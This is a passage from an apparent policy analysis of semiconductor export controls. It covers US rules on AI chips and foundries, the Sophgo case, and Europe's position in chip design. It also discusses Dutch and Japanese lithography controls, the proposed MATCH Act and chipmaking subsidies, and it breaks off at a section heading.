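The US government argues for controls because the same processor can serve civilian and military purposes. Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) officials wrote in 2023 that AI models trained on advanced chips can improve the design and use of weapons of mass destruction, conventional weapons and surveillance systems, and that China wants such models to surpass the military capabilities of the United States and its allies. The 2026 data-centre rule adds cyber-espionage and disinformation to these concerns. Nobody outside China can reliably check what a chip computes once it is there, so a promise of civilian use offers little assurance. This is a good reason to control chips by performance instead of stated purpose. It also explains why BIS often acts without much warning. In its view, a six-month delay in 2022 would have given Chinese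 buyers time to stockpile tools and components.

Critics object that buyers who cannot rely on American products will pay someone to build substitutes. A member of Congress passed on a constituent's warning that foreign products, including Chinese ones, would replace American ones. Other commenters predicted that companies outside the United States would redesign their products without American parts to avoid the paperwork. BIS replied that it shared the concern about controls that only one country imposes and had narrowed the rules where it could.

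The objection is strongest for ordinary components, where a European or Chinese alternative already exists and changing supplier takes a few months. It is weaker for AI processors. Chinese companies have strong reasons to want a domestic H100, but SMIC would have to manufacture it without EUV machines, which raises the risk of defects in so large a die. Controls on processors create demand for a substitute, while controls on machines limit the supply, so the processor controls depend heavily on the machine controls. China was also seeking substitutes before 2022. It set up a national investment fund for its chip industry in 2014 and would have kept spending under any American policy.

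The January 2026 policy reflects part of the objection, since every H200 sold in China takes a sale from a Chinese chip designer. The drawback is considerable, because by TPP one H200 does the work of almost seven H20s, and nine months earlier the same administration had considered the H20 too risky to sell without a licence. Chinese buyers will probably not give up their domestic suppliers in return. They have seen the rules change in 2022, 2023, 2025 and 2026, so a sensible company would buy all the H200s it can get and keep ordering Chinese chips.

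## How the rules bind chip designers and packaging firms outside the United States

The performance limits on the control list work only if the company that ships a chip knows how fast it is. A foundry often doesn't know, because it makes dies from a customer's layout file that its contract may forbid it to study. It then sends the dies wherever the customer asks. This gap let AI dies from Taiwan reach Huawei, the Chinese telecoms and chip company that American rules had cut off from TSMC in 2020.

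### The Sophgo case

In October 2024 the research company TechInsights took apart one of Huawei's Ascend 910B AI processors and found a die made by TSMC. TSMC traced the design to orders from Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer linked to the cryptocurrency-mining machine maker Bitmain. TSMC stopped shipments and told the American government. Sophgo denied any business with Huawei. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, later estimated that there were more than two million such dies. The United States added Sophgo to the Entity List in January 2025.

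Under 2023 guidance, foundries were supposed to treat any order for a product with more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory (HBM) as a warning sign and investigate it. In the rule that followed the Sophgo affair, BIS (2025) conceded that chips with fewer transistors could exceed the performance limits. A customer could also order a die just under the transistor threshold and pay an outside packaging firm to build it into a much faster product that the foundry would never see.

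### What a foundry must presume

Since 31 January 2025, foundries and packaging firms have had to start from suspicion. If a logic chip comes from a 16/14 nm process or a newer one, or uses three-dimensional transistors, they must presume that it belongs under 3A090.a, the stricter of the two entries for AI processors, and that its designer means it for data centres. The customer's word is not enough to rebut this. The rule offers three ways out:

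- **The designer's status.** An "approved" designer is on a list that BIS keeps. An "authorised" designer has its headquarters in Taiwan or a partner country, has no Chinese parent, and gives the foundry information to pass on to BIS. Either can supply a data sheet showing that the chip's TPP and performance density are below the 3A090.a limits.
- **Packaging by the foundry.** If the foundry packages the chip itself, outside China and other embargoed countries, it can attest that the finished product has fewer than 30 billion transistors.
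- **Packaging by an approved OSAT.** A packaging company on a second BIS list can make the same attestation.

For products without HBM, the limit for the two packaging routes rises to 35 billion transistors for shipments completed in 2027 and to 40 billion from 2029. The text gives no higher figure for 2028, which looks like a drafting slip. For products with HBM, the limit stays at 30 billion indefinitely. *BIS Issues Export Control Compliance Requirements for Semiconductor Fabricators* (2025), by the law firm WilmerHale, points out that there is no list of approved foundries. Any foundry may therefore use the second route if it packages in an acceptable place.

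A chip's transistor count is easier to check than its speed. The quick method is to multiply the die's area by the maximum number of transistors the process can fit into a square millimetre. For TSMC's 5 nm process, a common outside estimate of that density is 138 million, so a die reaches 30 billion transistors at about 217 mm². At 7 nm, with about 91 million, it takes 330 mm². A single die at 16 nm can't reach 30 billion, because the largest area a lithography machine can expose holds only about 25 billion. Real chips are less dense than the maximum, so a firm with a borderline case may instead use design software to count the transistors in the layout file. With either method, the firm must add up all the advanced logic dies in the package, which prevents a designer from avoiding the limit by splitting one big die into four.

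Transistor count is still only a rough measure of computing power. Nvidia's H100 has 80 billion transistors and a TPP of 15,832, or about 198 per billion transistors. At that rate, a chip would need only about 24 billion transistors to reach the 4,800 threshold. Performance doesn't scale exactly with transistor count, but BIS was probably too confident in calling it very unlikely that a chip under the 30 billion limit would be an advanced AI processor. Many large chips for networks or general computing also exceed that limit but are of little use for AI.

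### How the November 2026 rule narrows the routes

The new rule closes both packaging routes to designers in countries to which exports of advanced AI chips require a licence, now including Singapore and the four others added in November. *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려* (이, 2026) reports that a designer elsewhere also loses them if its ultimate parent has its headquarters in one of these countries. These designers can now rely only on their own status. The rule is meant to stop anyone from using Chinese money to set up a front company in Southeast Asia and order AI chips in pieces small enough to be allowed.

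The rules are a serious change for a genuine start-up in Singapore. Singapore is not among the partner countries whose designers count as authorised, so the company has to get onto the approved list to gain that status. A European company that designs its chips through a Singapore subsidiary has reason to check which of the two counts as the designer, because both location and ownership matter.

Chinese designers have lost more, because companies with a Chinese headquarters or parent cannot join BIS's approved list or be authorised. Until November, a Chinese company did not need a licence to have TSMC make a phone processor with 19 billion transistors and an approved firm package it. Now the foundry must treat that phone chip as a data-centre processor. Morrison Foerster note that the two packaging routes remain open to designers elsewhere. The public can comment on the change until 19 January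 2027.

### A European chip with 38 billion transistors

Suppose a start-up in Munich with no Chinese owners has TSMC make its processor in Taiwan at 5 nm, and the layout contains 38 billion transistors. The chip's actual TPP and performance density are below the limits for 3A090.a, but the company still has to get that accepted.

In December 2026, the German start-up counts as authorised once it agrees to give TSMC the required information, because Germany is a partner country. It sends a data sheet attesting to the two performance figures, which is enough to clear the chip with or without HBM. The start-up can then choose any packaging firm that can do the work and is not itself under restrictions, even if the firm is not on the approved list.

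Chip designers can keep authorised status without applying for approval until 31 December 2026. The cut-off was originally 13 April, but BIS's *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) moved it to give companies time to apply and officials time to decide. From January, a designer keeps the status only if it has applied, and only for 180 days from its application date. A designer that applies on 31 December is covered until 29 June 2027. Under a literal reading of the text, prompt applicants fare worst, because a designer that applied in June 2026 and is still waiting for an answer loses its status on 1 January.

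| Munich start-up's position | 38 billion transistors, no HBM | 38 billion transistors, with HBM |
|---|---|---|
| Approved or authorised | Its own data sheet; any suitable packaging firm | Its own data sheet; any suitable packaging firm |
| Neither, until the end of 2028 | No route | No route |
| Neither, from 2029 | Attestation by TSMC or an approved OSAT that packages the chip | No route |

The presumption that a chip is listed restricts companies in Europe less than it may appear to. BIS wrote it to work alongside the AI Diffusion Rule. Now that the rule is gone, a chip that TSMC must treat as listed can still be shipped from Taiwan to Munich without a licence. Shipping the same chip to a packaging plant in Malaysia requires a licence or a licence exception. BIS has kept an exception for manufacturing, but under the 2025 text it covers these chips only if their designer is approved or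 authorised.

The presumption also applies only to foundries and packaging firms. If the packager in Taiwan ships finished chips straight to a customer in Singapore, it must treat them as listed and get a licence. If it ships them to Munich first, the start-up can sell them to the same customer based on their real performance. The start-up can bear the detour and some legal advice, but they are hard to explain to a customer who could buy from an approved American competitor instead.

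### Who is on the lists

The original list of approved designers had 33 names, most of them American. The European Union companies were Infineon, the Finnish network company Nokia and the Dutch car-chip maker NXP. The list also included BAE Systems, Inc., the American arm of a British defence company. The Asian companies were MediaTek and Realtek of Taiwan, and Sony and Mitsubishi of Japan. The Franco-Italian chipmaker STMicroelectronics, Bosch and the Swedish network company Ericsson were not on the list. These three could still use authorised status, but that was meant to be temporary.

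To gain approval from the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), a company must describe its owners, its advanced products and any links with governments or armed forces, and agree to let American officials inspect its sites. A firm that designs processors for European defence or state supercomputers might well hesitate to accept these conditions. BIS can also withdraw its approval later.

Authorised designers face less scrutiny, but the foundry has to complete a questionnaire about each of them and report to BIS every quarter. Some of the questions are sensible, such as whether the customer is overpaying or has ordered far more chips than a company of its size could use. Others will flag many honest start-ups. One is whether the company's website is hosted in a different region from its office, as it is for many European firms that use American cloud services. Every "yes" is a warning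 sign that the foundry has to resolve before it ships.

BIS's *Supplement No. 7 to Part 740* (2025) lists 24 approved packaging and testing companies. Nine have their headquarters in Taiwan, including TSMC, ASE and UMC. Six are South Korean: Samsung, Doosan Tesna, LB Semicon, Nepes, SFA and Steco. One, Shinko, is Japanese, and five are American. The other three are based or mainly operate in Thailand, Malaysia and Brazil. None has its headquarters in Europe, although some of the American companies have plants there.

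Only a few companies on the list, such as TSMC, ASE, Amkor, Samsung and Intel, can join a large processor to HBM. Several others, including Ardentec, Doosan Tesna and KESM, mainly test chips. A European packaging company can apply to join the list, but it needs to be listed only to attract customers who are not approved or authorised designers themselves. Its lack of capacity is therefore a bigger obstacle than its absence from the list.

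### Six weeks without design software

Washington can also intervene long before a chip reaches a foundry. Since August 2022 it has required licences to send China the software used to design gate-all-around transistors, the type found in 2 nm chips. In late May 2025 it extended the requirement to chip design software in general, through letters to Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens EDA. It published no rule and gave the companies no time to prepare. Synopsys told its staff to stop sales and services in China and withdrew its financial forecasts.

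The three companies hold roughly three-quarters of the world market, and more at the leading edge. Foundries develop each new process with them and certify particular versions of their tools to work with the process design kit. If a designer switches to an uncertified tool, the layout may fail the foundry's checks, or it may pass and the chip may not work. Chinese suppliers such as Empyrean have good tools for some steps, particularly in analogue design, but not a complete set for the newest digital chips.

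In early July the government withdrew the letters as part of a trade deal under which China was to speed up exports of rare earths. The restriction had lasted about six weeks, which was too short to show what a longer cut-off would do, because installed software generally keeps running until its licence key expires and a chip takes a year or more to design. The damage to the suppliers was easier to see. In September Synopsys reported weak sales of licensed circuit blocks and partly blamed the disruption to new Chinese projects. Its shares fell by more than a third in a day, though it had other problems too.

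The treatment of Siemens is the most instructive part of the episode for Europe. Siemens is German, but that did not exempt its design software, which comes from the former Mentor Graphics of Oregon, bought in 2017, and is still subject to American law. No American government has threatened to cut off European designers, and doing so would hurt Synopsys and Cadence badly. Still, the letters showed that a cutoff could happen within days, and that access to design software can be used as leverage in a dispute about something else.

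### How much chip design Europe has

IC Insights estimates that European companies made about 1% of the world's fabless chip sales in 2021, down from 4% in 2010. Takeovers caused much of the decline. Qualcomm bought Britain's CSR and Intel bought Germany's Lantiq in 2015, and Renesas of Japan bought Dialog Semiconductor in 2021. In 2024, the Japanese investor SoftBank bought Graphcore, the British company that once looked like Europe's best hope in AI processors. Nvidia's growth since 2021 has probably reduced the European share further.

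The 1% figure makes European chip design look weaker than it is, because it leaves out companies with their own factories. Infineon, NXP and STMicroelectronics together sold about $40 billion of chips in 2024, and they design most of those chips themselves. They are very good at microcontrollers, power electronics, sensors and radar for cars. NXP has designed car processors for TSMC's 5 nm process, so Europe has engineers who can work at that level, but it lacks companies that sell large digital processors in volume, which is where most of the growth in chip design has been.

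SiPearl, a French company founded in 2019, designed Rhea1 as its first processor. The chip has 80 cores licensed from Arm, 61 billion transistors and built-in HBM, and TSMC makes it on a 6 nm process. It falls far outside the limits of both packaging routes in the American rule, now and after 2029, so its clearance depends entirely on SiPearl's status as a designer. A data sheet should easily be enough to clear it, since a general-purpose processor does far less arithmetic than an AI chip of the same size. SiPearl finished the design in mid-2025, years later than planned. By then JUPITER, the German supercomputer for which Rhea1 was partly intended, already had about 24,000 Nvidia processors, and Rhea1 was to go into a smaller section of the machine.

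Axelera, a Dutch start-up, makes AI chips for cameras, robots and factory equipment. Its Metis chip performs 214 trillion 8-bit operations per second, which gives a TPP of 1,712. That is just above 1,600, the level at which a data-centre chip can be listed if it is dense enough. Metis isn't listed because Axelera doesn't sell it for data centres, but a foundry must presume that it does until Axelera attests otherwise. Axelera advertises up to 629 trillion operations per second for Metis's successor, Europa. If that figure doesn't rely on skipping zeros, Europa has a TPP of 5,032 and is listed whatever its market. BIS has easier procedures for listed chips not meant for data centres, but a small company like Axelera would still need American export lawyers to sell Europa in parts of Asia.

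Britain's Arm is far more successful than either, and nearly every smartphone uses its processor designs. It is debatable whether Arm counts as a European asset, because Britain is outside the EU, SoftBank owns about nine-tenths of the company, and its shares trade in New York. Arm also has to follow export controls. In 2022 the Financial Times reported that Arm had decided not to offer its fastest server cores to China's Alibaba because it expected Britain and the United States to refuse licences.

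Europe's main alternative is RISC-V, an open instruction set. An instruction set defines the basic commands a processor can carry out, and anyone may build a processor around RISC-V without paying for a licence. The organisation that maintains it moved from the United States to Switzerland in 2020 to reassure members worried about American politics. In 2025 the EU and participating countries started DARE, a €240 million project to develop three RISC-V chips for supercomputers. Axelera, the Spanish company Openchip and the German company Codasip each lead the development of one chip, though Codasip put itself up for sale a few months after the project started. Axelera's share of the public money is up to €61.6 million, roughly what Nvidia spent on research and development every two days in its 2025 financial year.

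An open instruction set defines the instructions a processor must run, but someone still has to design the processor. Designers also need the circuits that connect a chip to memory and to other chips, which most license from Synopsys or Cadence because a mistake there can ruin the whole product. The EU's shared design platform, which the Belgian research centre imec coordinates, is meant to lower these costs by giving start-ups online access to design software and circuit blocks, and help with getting test chips made. This could matter a good deal to a team of ten people who can't afford commercial licences. For advanced chips, though, the software has to come from the same three suppliers, so the platform makes their tools more affordable but doesn't reduce dependence on them. Open-source tools are an alternative for simpler chips. The German research institute IHP publishes a free design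 kit for its 130 nm process, which is more than twenty years behind the technology used in the processors that SiPearl wants to replace.

A European designer with a good AI processor therefore still needs American software, a foundry in Taiwan or South Korea, and HBM from outside Europe. After December it will also need a decision from BIS on its status. The status is the easiest of these to obtain and costs little to apply for, so a designer with a chip above 30 billion transistors has no good reason to miss the deadline. Software and manufacturing are much harder to replace, and neither RISC-V nor more European capital would remove the dependence on them. Europe is stronger in the machines that those foundries use, though American rules cover these machines too.

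## How controls on chipmaking machines bind the Netherlands and Japan

Because lithography machines are huge and few in number, they are far easier to track than AI processors, which smugglers can hide in ordinary freight. In its second-quarter results, ASML (2026) put its capacity for the year at about 65 standard EUV machines and 130 immersion DUV machines. The manufacturer's engineers have to assemble each machine at the customer's factory, and they usually return to maintain it.

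Buyers also have almost no alternative suppliers. ASML alone makes EUV machines, and the only other established supplier of immersion DUV machines is Nikon of Japan, which sells far fewer. A newcomer would have to copy ASML's supply network as well as its machines. ASML's *2025 Annual Report* counts 5,100 suppliers. The German company Zeiss makes the optics, and ASML's subsidiary Cymer builds light sources in San Diego, which gives the United States leverage over a Dutch product.

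### What repeated exposure can achieve

How many exposures a layer needs depends on the narrowest line the machine can print in a dense pattern, which is roughly

line width = k × wavelength / NA

NA, the numerical aperture, describes how wide a cone of light the optics can gather. It is 1.35 for immersion DUV and 0.33 for standard EUV. The factor k covers everything else in the process and cannot fall below 0.25 for a single exposure. The limit for immersion DUV is therefore 0.25 × 193 / 1.35, or about 36 nanometres. In practice, it prints 38 nm lines with 38 nm gaps, so the pattern repeats every 76 nm. With EUV, the pattern can repeat about every 26 nm.

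The finest wires in TSMC's 7 nm process repeat every 40 nm, and those in its 5 nm process every 28 nm. An EUV machine can print either in one exposure, while an immersion machine needs two exposures for the 7 nm process's wires and, in effect, four for the 5 nm process's.

Those exposures have to line up. If two of them interleave to make lines with 20 nm gaps, an error of 2.4 nm leaves one gap 12% too narrow and the next 12% too wide. Engineers call this error overlay, and governments use it to decide which immersion machines need a licence. The extra passes also lower yield. If each one spoiled 1% of the dies, twenty would leave a factory with 82% of the chips it could otherwise have sold. The factory would also have to pay for the additional machine time.

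### What the Netherlands and Japan restrict

EUV machines were already on the list of the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 42 countries that agree on which sensitive goods to control. ASML therefore needed a Dutch licence to deliver one that SMIC ordered in 2018. The US government lobbied against the sale, and in 2019 the Dutch government let the licence expire. ASML has never shipped an EUV machine to China, as Stanciuc reports in *Dutch government pushes back on US MATCH Act* (2026).

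Controls on immersion DUV machines came later. The United States, the Netherlands and Japan reached an understanding in January 2023. From September of that year, ASML needed a Dutch licence to export immersion machines with an overlay of 1.5 nm or better, which meant the NXT:2000i and newer models. The Dutch rule also covers certain deposition machines, and software and technology for the listed equipment. Around the end of 2023, the Dutch government partly revoked a licence it had already granted for two of the newest models.

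The American rule of October 2023 went further and covered machines with an overlay of up to 2.4 nm if they were going to advanced Chinese factories. This included two older models, the NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i, and ASML had to ask Washington for permission to ship them from the Netherlands. The Dutch government regained control of the licensing in September 2024, when it adopted the American threshold and extended its own licence requirement to both models. ASML then had to apply to The Hague instead of Washington.

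Japan's list took effect in July 2023 and has 23 entries: eleven for deposition, four for lithography, three each for cleaning and etching, and one each for heat treatment and inspection. It is broader than the Dutch list because Japanese companies lead in more steps of chipmaking. Tokyo Electron, for instance, makes nearly all the machines that apply and develop the resist used in EUV lithography. Exporters need an individual licence for all but 42 friendly destinations. The Japanese government said at the time that the measure was not aimed at any particular country, and the list does not name China.

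### How American law spares its allies

In December 2024 the United States extended its controls to many chipmaking machines built abroad, using the foreign direct product rule and a zero threshold for American content. But it exempted machines shipped from 33 countries, including Japan, the Netherlands, Germany and most other EU members. These countries had equivalent controls or Washington trusted them to adopt them, and many make hardly any of this equipment.

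South Korea, Taiwan, Israel, Singapore and Malaysia are not exempt, so a toolmaker shipping from one of them may need an American licence. The exemption depends on where the machine comes from, so this also matters to European companies. ASM International, a Dutch maker of deposition machines, does much of its manufacturing in Singapore.

In October 2022 the United States also barred its citizens and residents from supporting advanced chip production in China without a licence, and ASML told its American staff to stop serving customers there. A year later the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) exempted those who work for companies headquartered in allied countries. BIS can withdraw this exemption at its discretion.

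### Who decides in Europe

The EU is responsible for trade policy, but its treaties leave national security to member states, and export controls involve both. The EU Dual-Use Regulation of 2021 sets a common list of goods with both civilian and military uses that need a licence to leave the EU. The Commission updates the list, but national authorities decide on the licences. ASML therefore applies to the Dutch government, and EU institutions in Brussels cannot overrule the decision.

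The regulation also lets a government add its own items for reasons of public security, as the Netherlands did with immersion DUV. Other members may apply the Dutch entry to their own exporters, but they don't have to. This makes little difference for lithography, since ASML ships its machines from the Netherlands. But companies in Germany and Austria make deposition and bonding equipment, and if national lists differ, a Chinese buyer could turn to a member state that doesn't control the equipment it wants.

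For years the EU's common list mostly followed the Wassenaar Arrangement, which adds items only by consensus. Russia is a member and has blocked many new entries since 2022. The Commission responded in January 2024 with a white paper calling for a forum where governments could coordinate their controls politically. In 2025 it recommended that governments consult one another before adding items to their national lists, and it put several kinds of chipmaking equipment on the common list without waiting for Russia's agreement.

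The Dutch government wants European support in its dispute with Washington but wants to keep control of its own export decisions. Joint EU decisions would make it harder for the United States to press one country at a time, but they would also give 26 other governments a say over the exports of the Netherlands' largest company.

### What the MATCH Act would change

In April 2026 members of both parties introduced the U.S. Senate's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026), which would turn the present understanding with allies into an ultimatum. It would cover all immersion DUV machines, whatever their overlay, and several kinds of etching and deposition equipment. Allies that make this equipment would have 150 days to stop selling it to China, and to stop supplying or servicing a set of named Chinese companies and advanced factories. If an ally refused,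 the Commerce Department would have to claim jurisdiction over its equipment and impose the ban itself, either directly or by restricting the use of essential American components, such as light sources from San Diego.

The bill defines servicing broadly enough to include repair, calibration, software updates, training and advice over the internet. An engineer at ASML's headquarters in Veldhoven could therefore break the rule by helping SMIC with a fault over a video call.

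Michael Baumgartner, the bill's sponsor in the U.S. House, later offered a softer version, the *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026).

| Provision | Senate bill | House substitute |
|---|---|---|
| Time for allies to act | 150 days, plus up to 90 more | 240 days, plus up to 60 more |
| Treatment of licence applications | Policy of denial | Presumption of denial |
| Immersion DUV | All machines, by name | Machines that match entries on the US control list |
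| Companies and factories under the strictest limits | Advanced Chinese factories; SMIC, Huawei, Hua Hong and the memory makers CXMT and YMTC; Chinese toolmakers; partners of these companies | Advanced factories in China; SMIC, CXMT and YMTC; Chinese toolmakers |
| Expiry | None | After five years |

Both versions make allowances for foreign-owned factories already operating in China, such as Samsung's memory plant in Xi'an. If the president signed the bill on 31 December 2026, the Senate text would give allies until 30 May 2027, or 28 August with the extension. The House text would give them until 28 August, or 27 October with the extension.

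The Senate bill's clause on partners is carelessly drafted. It covers any company that has a joint venture, a joint research agreement or a "technology transfer or collaboration agreement" with the named firms, even if the company has no factories in China. STMicroelectronics has arranged for Hua Hong to make some of its microcontrollers in China, so the bill, read literally, could stop allied toolmakers from supplying STMicroelectronics in France and Italy. The bill's sponsors are very unlikely to want that. The House substitute drops the clause.

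The Senate bill would also keep controlling immersion DUV machines after they had lost their strategic value, because it lists them regardless of how many China can make itself. Officials may leave out other types of machine if China already makes enough to meet 75% of the demand in China and the other countries of concern, at a quality that chipmakers outside those countries would accept.

### The Dutch refusal and the vote in Congress

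A spokesperson for the Dutch foreign ministry called extraterritorial measures "unacceptable between partners" in November 2026, according to Stanciuc. Foreign minister Tom Berendsen repeated the objection on a visit to Beijing and said that the Netherlands would keep making its own decisions about exports, according to The News International's *Dutch minister comes forward about plans for US MATCH bill* (2026). Foreign trade minister Sjoerd Sjoerdsma told parliament on 26 November that the government would try to keep the MATCH Act from taking effect even if Congress passed it, but did not explain how, according to *The Netherlands to do everything in its power to block MATCH Act* (2026) by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua.

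Sjoerdsma also argued that the bill goes "too far" because it covers technology that cannot make AI chips. He has a point about the named companies, since a ban on supplying everything to SMIC would include simple machines for its oldest production lines. His argument is weaker for immersion DUV machines, because even the older models can make 7 nm chips with repeated exposure.

Prime minister Rob Jetten called the bill "extremely unwise and unnecessary" on 4 December and promised a letter to Congress. He said several European countries had offered support, according to Xinhua's *Dutch trade minister plans U.S. visit to oppose MATCH Act* (2026). The European Commission supports the Dutch position. Its trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, said in early December that allies should agree on export restrictions through consultation, as IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027*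 (2026) reports. The bill would also be awkward for Japan, whose government has always maintained that its own list singles out no country. It could not keep saying so after adopting a ban on sales to China.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced the MATCH Act on 22 April, according to the American Institute of Physics tracking page *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act of 2026*. Its supporters then tried to attach it to the annual defence bill, which Congress nearly always passes. In July, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), from Senator Jim Banks's office, carried a report that the leading amendment to the Senate's version would include the act. Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed a package of chip export bills on 3 December (Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026)). Days later, Banks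 said that the defence bill contained export-control legislation by several senators, including Pete Ricketts, the MATCH Act's Senate sponsor (IANS's *Republican Senator says US must pass chip export-control law now* (2026)).

The Match Act's passage is still uncertain. Democratic senator Ruben Gallego considers the bill too broad and has said it may slip to 2027 if Congress cannot amend it in time. Dutch trade minister Sjoerdsma planned to spend two days in Washington asking the government and members of Congress for changes (Darroch, 2026, *Trade minister Sjoerdsma to fly to US to lobby against Match Act*). A delay would help the Dutch, but Gallego expects enough votes to keep restricting advanced chip technology.

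### How much ASML sells to China

China accounted for 33% of ASML's €32.7 billion in sales in 2025, or about €10.8 billion, according to IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026). The company expects a share of about 20% in 2026, according to Zhang's *ASML calls US restrictions on DUV sales to China counterproductive* (2026), published in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. ASML's October guidance for full-year sales was €44 billion to €45 billion, according to 金融界's *阿斯麦三季度净销售额116.62亿欧元创新高，连续第三个季度上调全年营收展望* (2026). A fifth of that is about €9 billion, roughly a sixth less than China's 2025 total. China's share is falling much faster than its purchases because customers elsewhere are buying much more.

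Estimates of what the bill would cost ASML vary with what they include. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) estimates that up to $9 billion of sales are at risk, close to everything ASML expects to sell in China. Roger Dassen, ASML's finance chief, gives a lower figure of 14% to 15% of revenue and 16% to 17% of operating income. His figure almost certainly includes lost sales of new machines, although IO+ presents it as the effect of a full servicing ban. ASML earned €5.25 billion worldwide from service and upgrades in the first half of 2026. At that rate, 14% to 15% of the year's total sales would equal about three-fifths of its worldwide service and upgrade income.

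### The case for cutting off service

The bill's supporters point out that, under the present rules, a Chinese factory that cannot buy from an American toolmaker may be able to buy from a Dutch or Japanese one, which helps China and penalises the American company. CSIS's *New Momentum, Old Problems* describes closing this gap as the bill's stated aim. *Baumgartner Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Tighten Controls on Sensitive Chipmaking Equipment* (2026), from the congressman's office, presents it as a matter of national security.

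Servicing is the strongest part of their case because it reaches machines that China already has. Chinese buyers prepared for tighter sales rules, taking nearly half of ASML's new machine sales by value in the first half of 2024, far more than in normal years. IO+ reports that CXMT and YMTC have stockpiled enough DUV machines for three years of expansion. If that is right, a ban on new sales would have little effect on either company before about 2029. IO+ also writes that yields in Chinese factories would fall within 12 to 18 months without ASML's maintenance. It gives no source for either claim. The number of ASML machines in China is also unclear. IO+ reports more than 300, while other estimates are around 1,400, perhaps because the lower figure leaves out older types.

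A servicing ban would probably hurt chip production, but how soon is less certain. Lasers and other parts wear out, and a machine that nobody recalibrates gradually aligns layers less accurately. Printing a layer in several exposures tolerates the least misalignment, so 7 nm production should suffer well before a 28 nm line that prints most layers in one pass. The ban is therefore better aimed at AI chips than Sjoerdsma's criticism suggests.

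The closest real test came in October 2022, when American toolmakers withdrew their engineers from YMTC's factories within days of the new American rules. The company suffered but stayed in production, and it has since brought out more advanced memory chips. This is only partial evidence about lithography, because YMTC's chips depend mainly on etching and deposition, for which China has capable domestic suppliers, and because ASML did not pull out at the same time. Still, it suggests that factories can improvise for longer than a forecast of 12 to 18 months implies, by hiring experienced engineers and taking parts from spare machines.

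Chinese buyers probably could not build a second large stockpile during the months of notice in the bill. At its present capacity, ASML can make about 53 immersion machines in 150 days and about 85 in 240 days, for the entire world. Chinese buyers would have to compete for those machines with customers who are already short of equipment.

### Lost sales, research and Chinese substitutes

ASML earns enough to maintain its research spending even if the controls shrink its market. Opponents argue that its sales fund the research that keeps it ahead, so a smaller market means less research. That is sound as a general principle, but ASML's profits in 2026 far exceed the amount at stake. The company spent €4.7 billion on research and development in 2025. A 15% cut, matching Dassen's estimate of lost revenue, would save about €0.7 billion. Its net profit in the third quarter of 2026 alone was €4.96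 billion.

ASML could also sell many of the machines elsewhere. It plans to expand its immersion capacity by 30% in 2027, but 金融界 reports that the company has since concluded this will not meet demand. Customers expect shortages until at least 2028. The argument about research will be more convincing if the AI boom fades and Chinese orders again make up a third of sales.

Dassen also objects that the act would speed up China's development of competing machines. In the same month, ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, said that Chinese lithography makers had made no significant progress and lacked motivation, according to Caixin's *光刻机巨头ASML三季度营收创新高 开始接洽2030年订单* (2026). The two statements are compatible, since a ban would supply the motivation. Dassen has an interest in stopping the act, and Fouquet has an interest in reassuring shareholders.

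EUV is a useful precedent because China has never been able to buy it. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a Chinese team had built a prototype that produced EUV light but had not yet made working chips. Blocking sales led to a serious attempt at a substitute, but more than six years later there was still no product. Immersion DUV is older and simpler, so China should need less time to copy it. Chinese factories have so far mostly preferred to buy from ASML, which has left Chinese lithography makers with few customers to learn from. But a factory that can no longer get its ASML machines repaired would have good reason to accept a worse domestic one.

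Japan is at greater risk than the Netherlands of permanently losing the Chinese market. Tokyo Electron made about two-fifths of its sales in China in the year to March 2025, a larger share than ASML's. It competes there with Naura and AMEC, Chinese companies that already sell etching and deposition machines in volume. If a ban cut off a Chinese factory's Japanese supplier, the factory could replace many of these machines within a year or two, and would have little reason to switch back if the ban ended.

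## How subsidies in the United States and Asia change where factories are built

Many of the chipmaking machines that China cannot buy go into factories subsidised by other governments. Since 2020 the United States, Japan, South Korea and India have offered chipmakers far more public money than before. China has enlarged a programme it began in 2014, and Taiwan has cut taxes for its biggest technology companies. This support can reduce the cost of building a factory in a particular place, but it does much less to keep the factory busy afterwards.

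### What a subsidy does to the cost of a wafer

In a hypothetical but realistic case, a company spends $20 billion on a factory that can process 20,000 wafers a month and writes off the whole sum over five years.

capital cost per wafer = investment × (1 − subsidy) / (60 months × wafers per month × share of capacity in use)

| Subsidy | Capacity in use | Capital cost per wafer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | $16,700 |
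| 35% | 100% | $10,800 |
| 35% | 65% | $16,700 |
| 35% | 60% | $18,100 |
| None | 60% | $27,800 |

A subsidy for 35% of a factory's capital cost offsets the capital cost of leaving 35% of its capacity idle. At 60% use, the subsidised factory has a higher capital cost per wafer than an unsubsidised factory running at full capacity. Staff, chemicals and electricity are additional costs. The government pays the subsidy once, around the time of construction, so the factory still needs steady orders every month after that.

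The US government awarded Samsung $4.7 billion, mostly for a plant in Taylor, Texas, but Samsung slowed the work because it had too few customers. The project recovered after Tesla placed a $16.5 billion order in July 2025.

Estimates of how much more an American factory costs vary widely, partly because they measure different things. In 2020 Boston Consulting Group and the Semiconductor Industry Association, the American industry's lobby, estimated that building an advanced factory and running it for ten years cost about 30% more in the United States than in Taiwan or South Korea, and up to 50% more than in China. They attributed 40% to 70% of the gap to more generous incentives abroad. In 2025 TechInsights compared only the cost of processing a wafer, and found TSMC's plant in Arizona less than 10% more expensive than its plants in Taiwan. The plants use the same machines, and labour is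 a small part of the cost of processing a wafer. AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, said that year that chips from Arizona cost her company between 5% and 20% more.

The lower figures come from a working factory, so they are probably the better guide to TSMC's costs, though a less experienced company would have higher costs. If a wafer costs $20,000 to make in Taiwan, a 10% gap is $2,000, while the 35% subsidy in the example is worth about $5,800 a wafer at full capacity. An American factory running at full capacity should therefore be able to compete on cost.

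### Grants, a tax credit and a share of Intel

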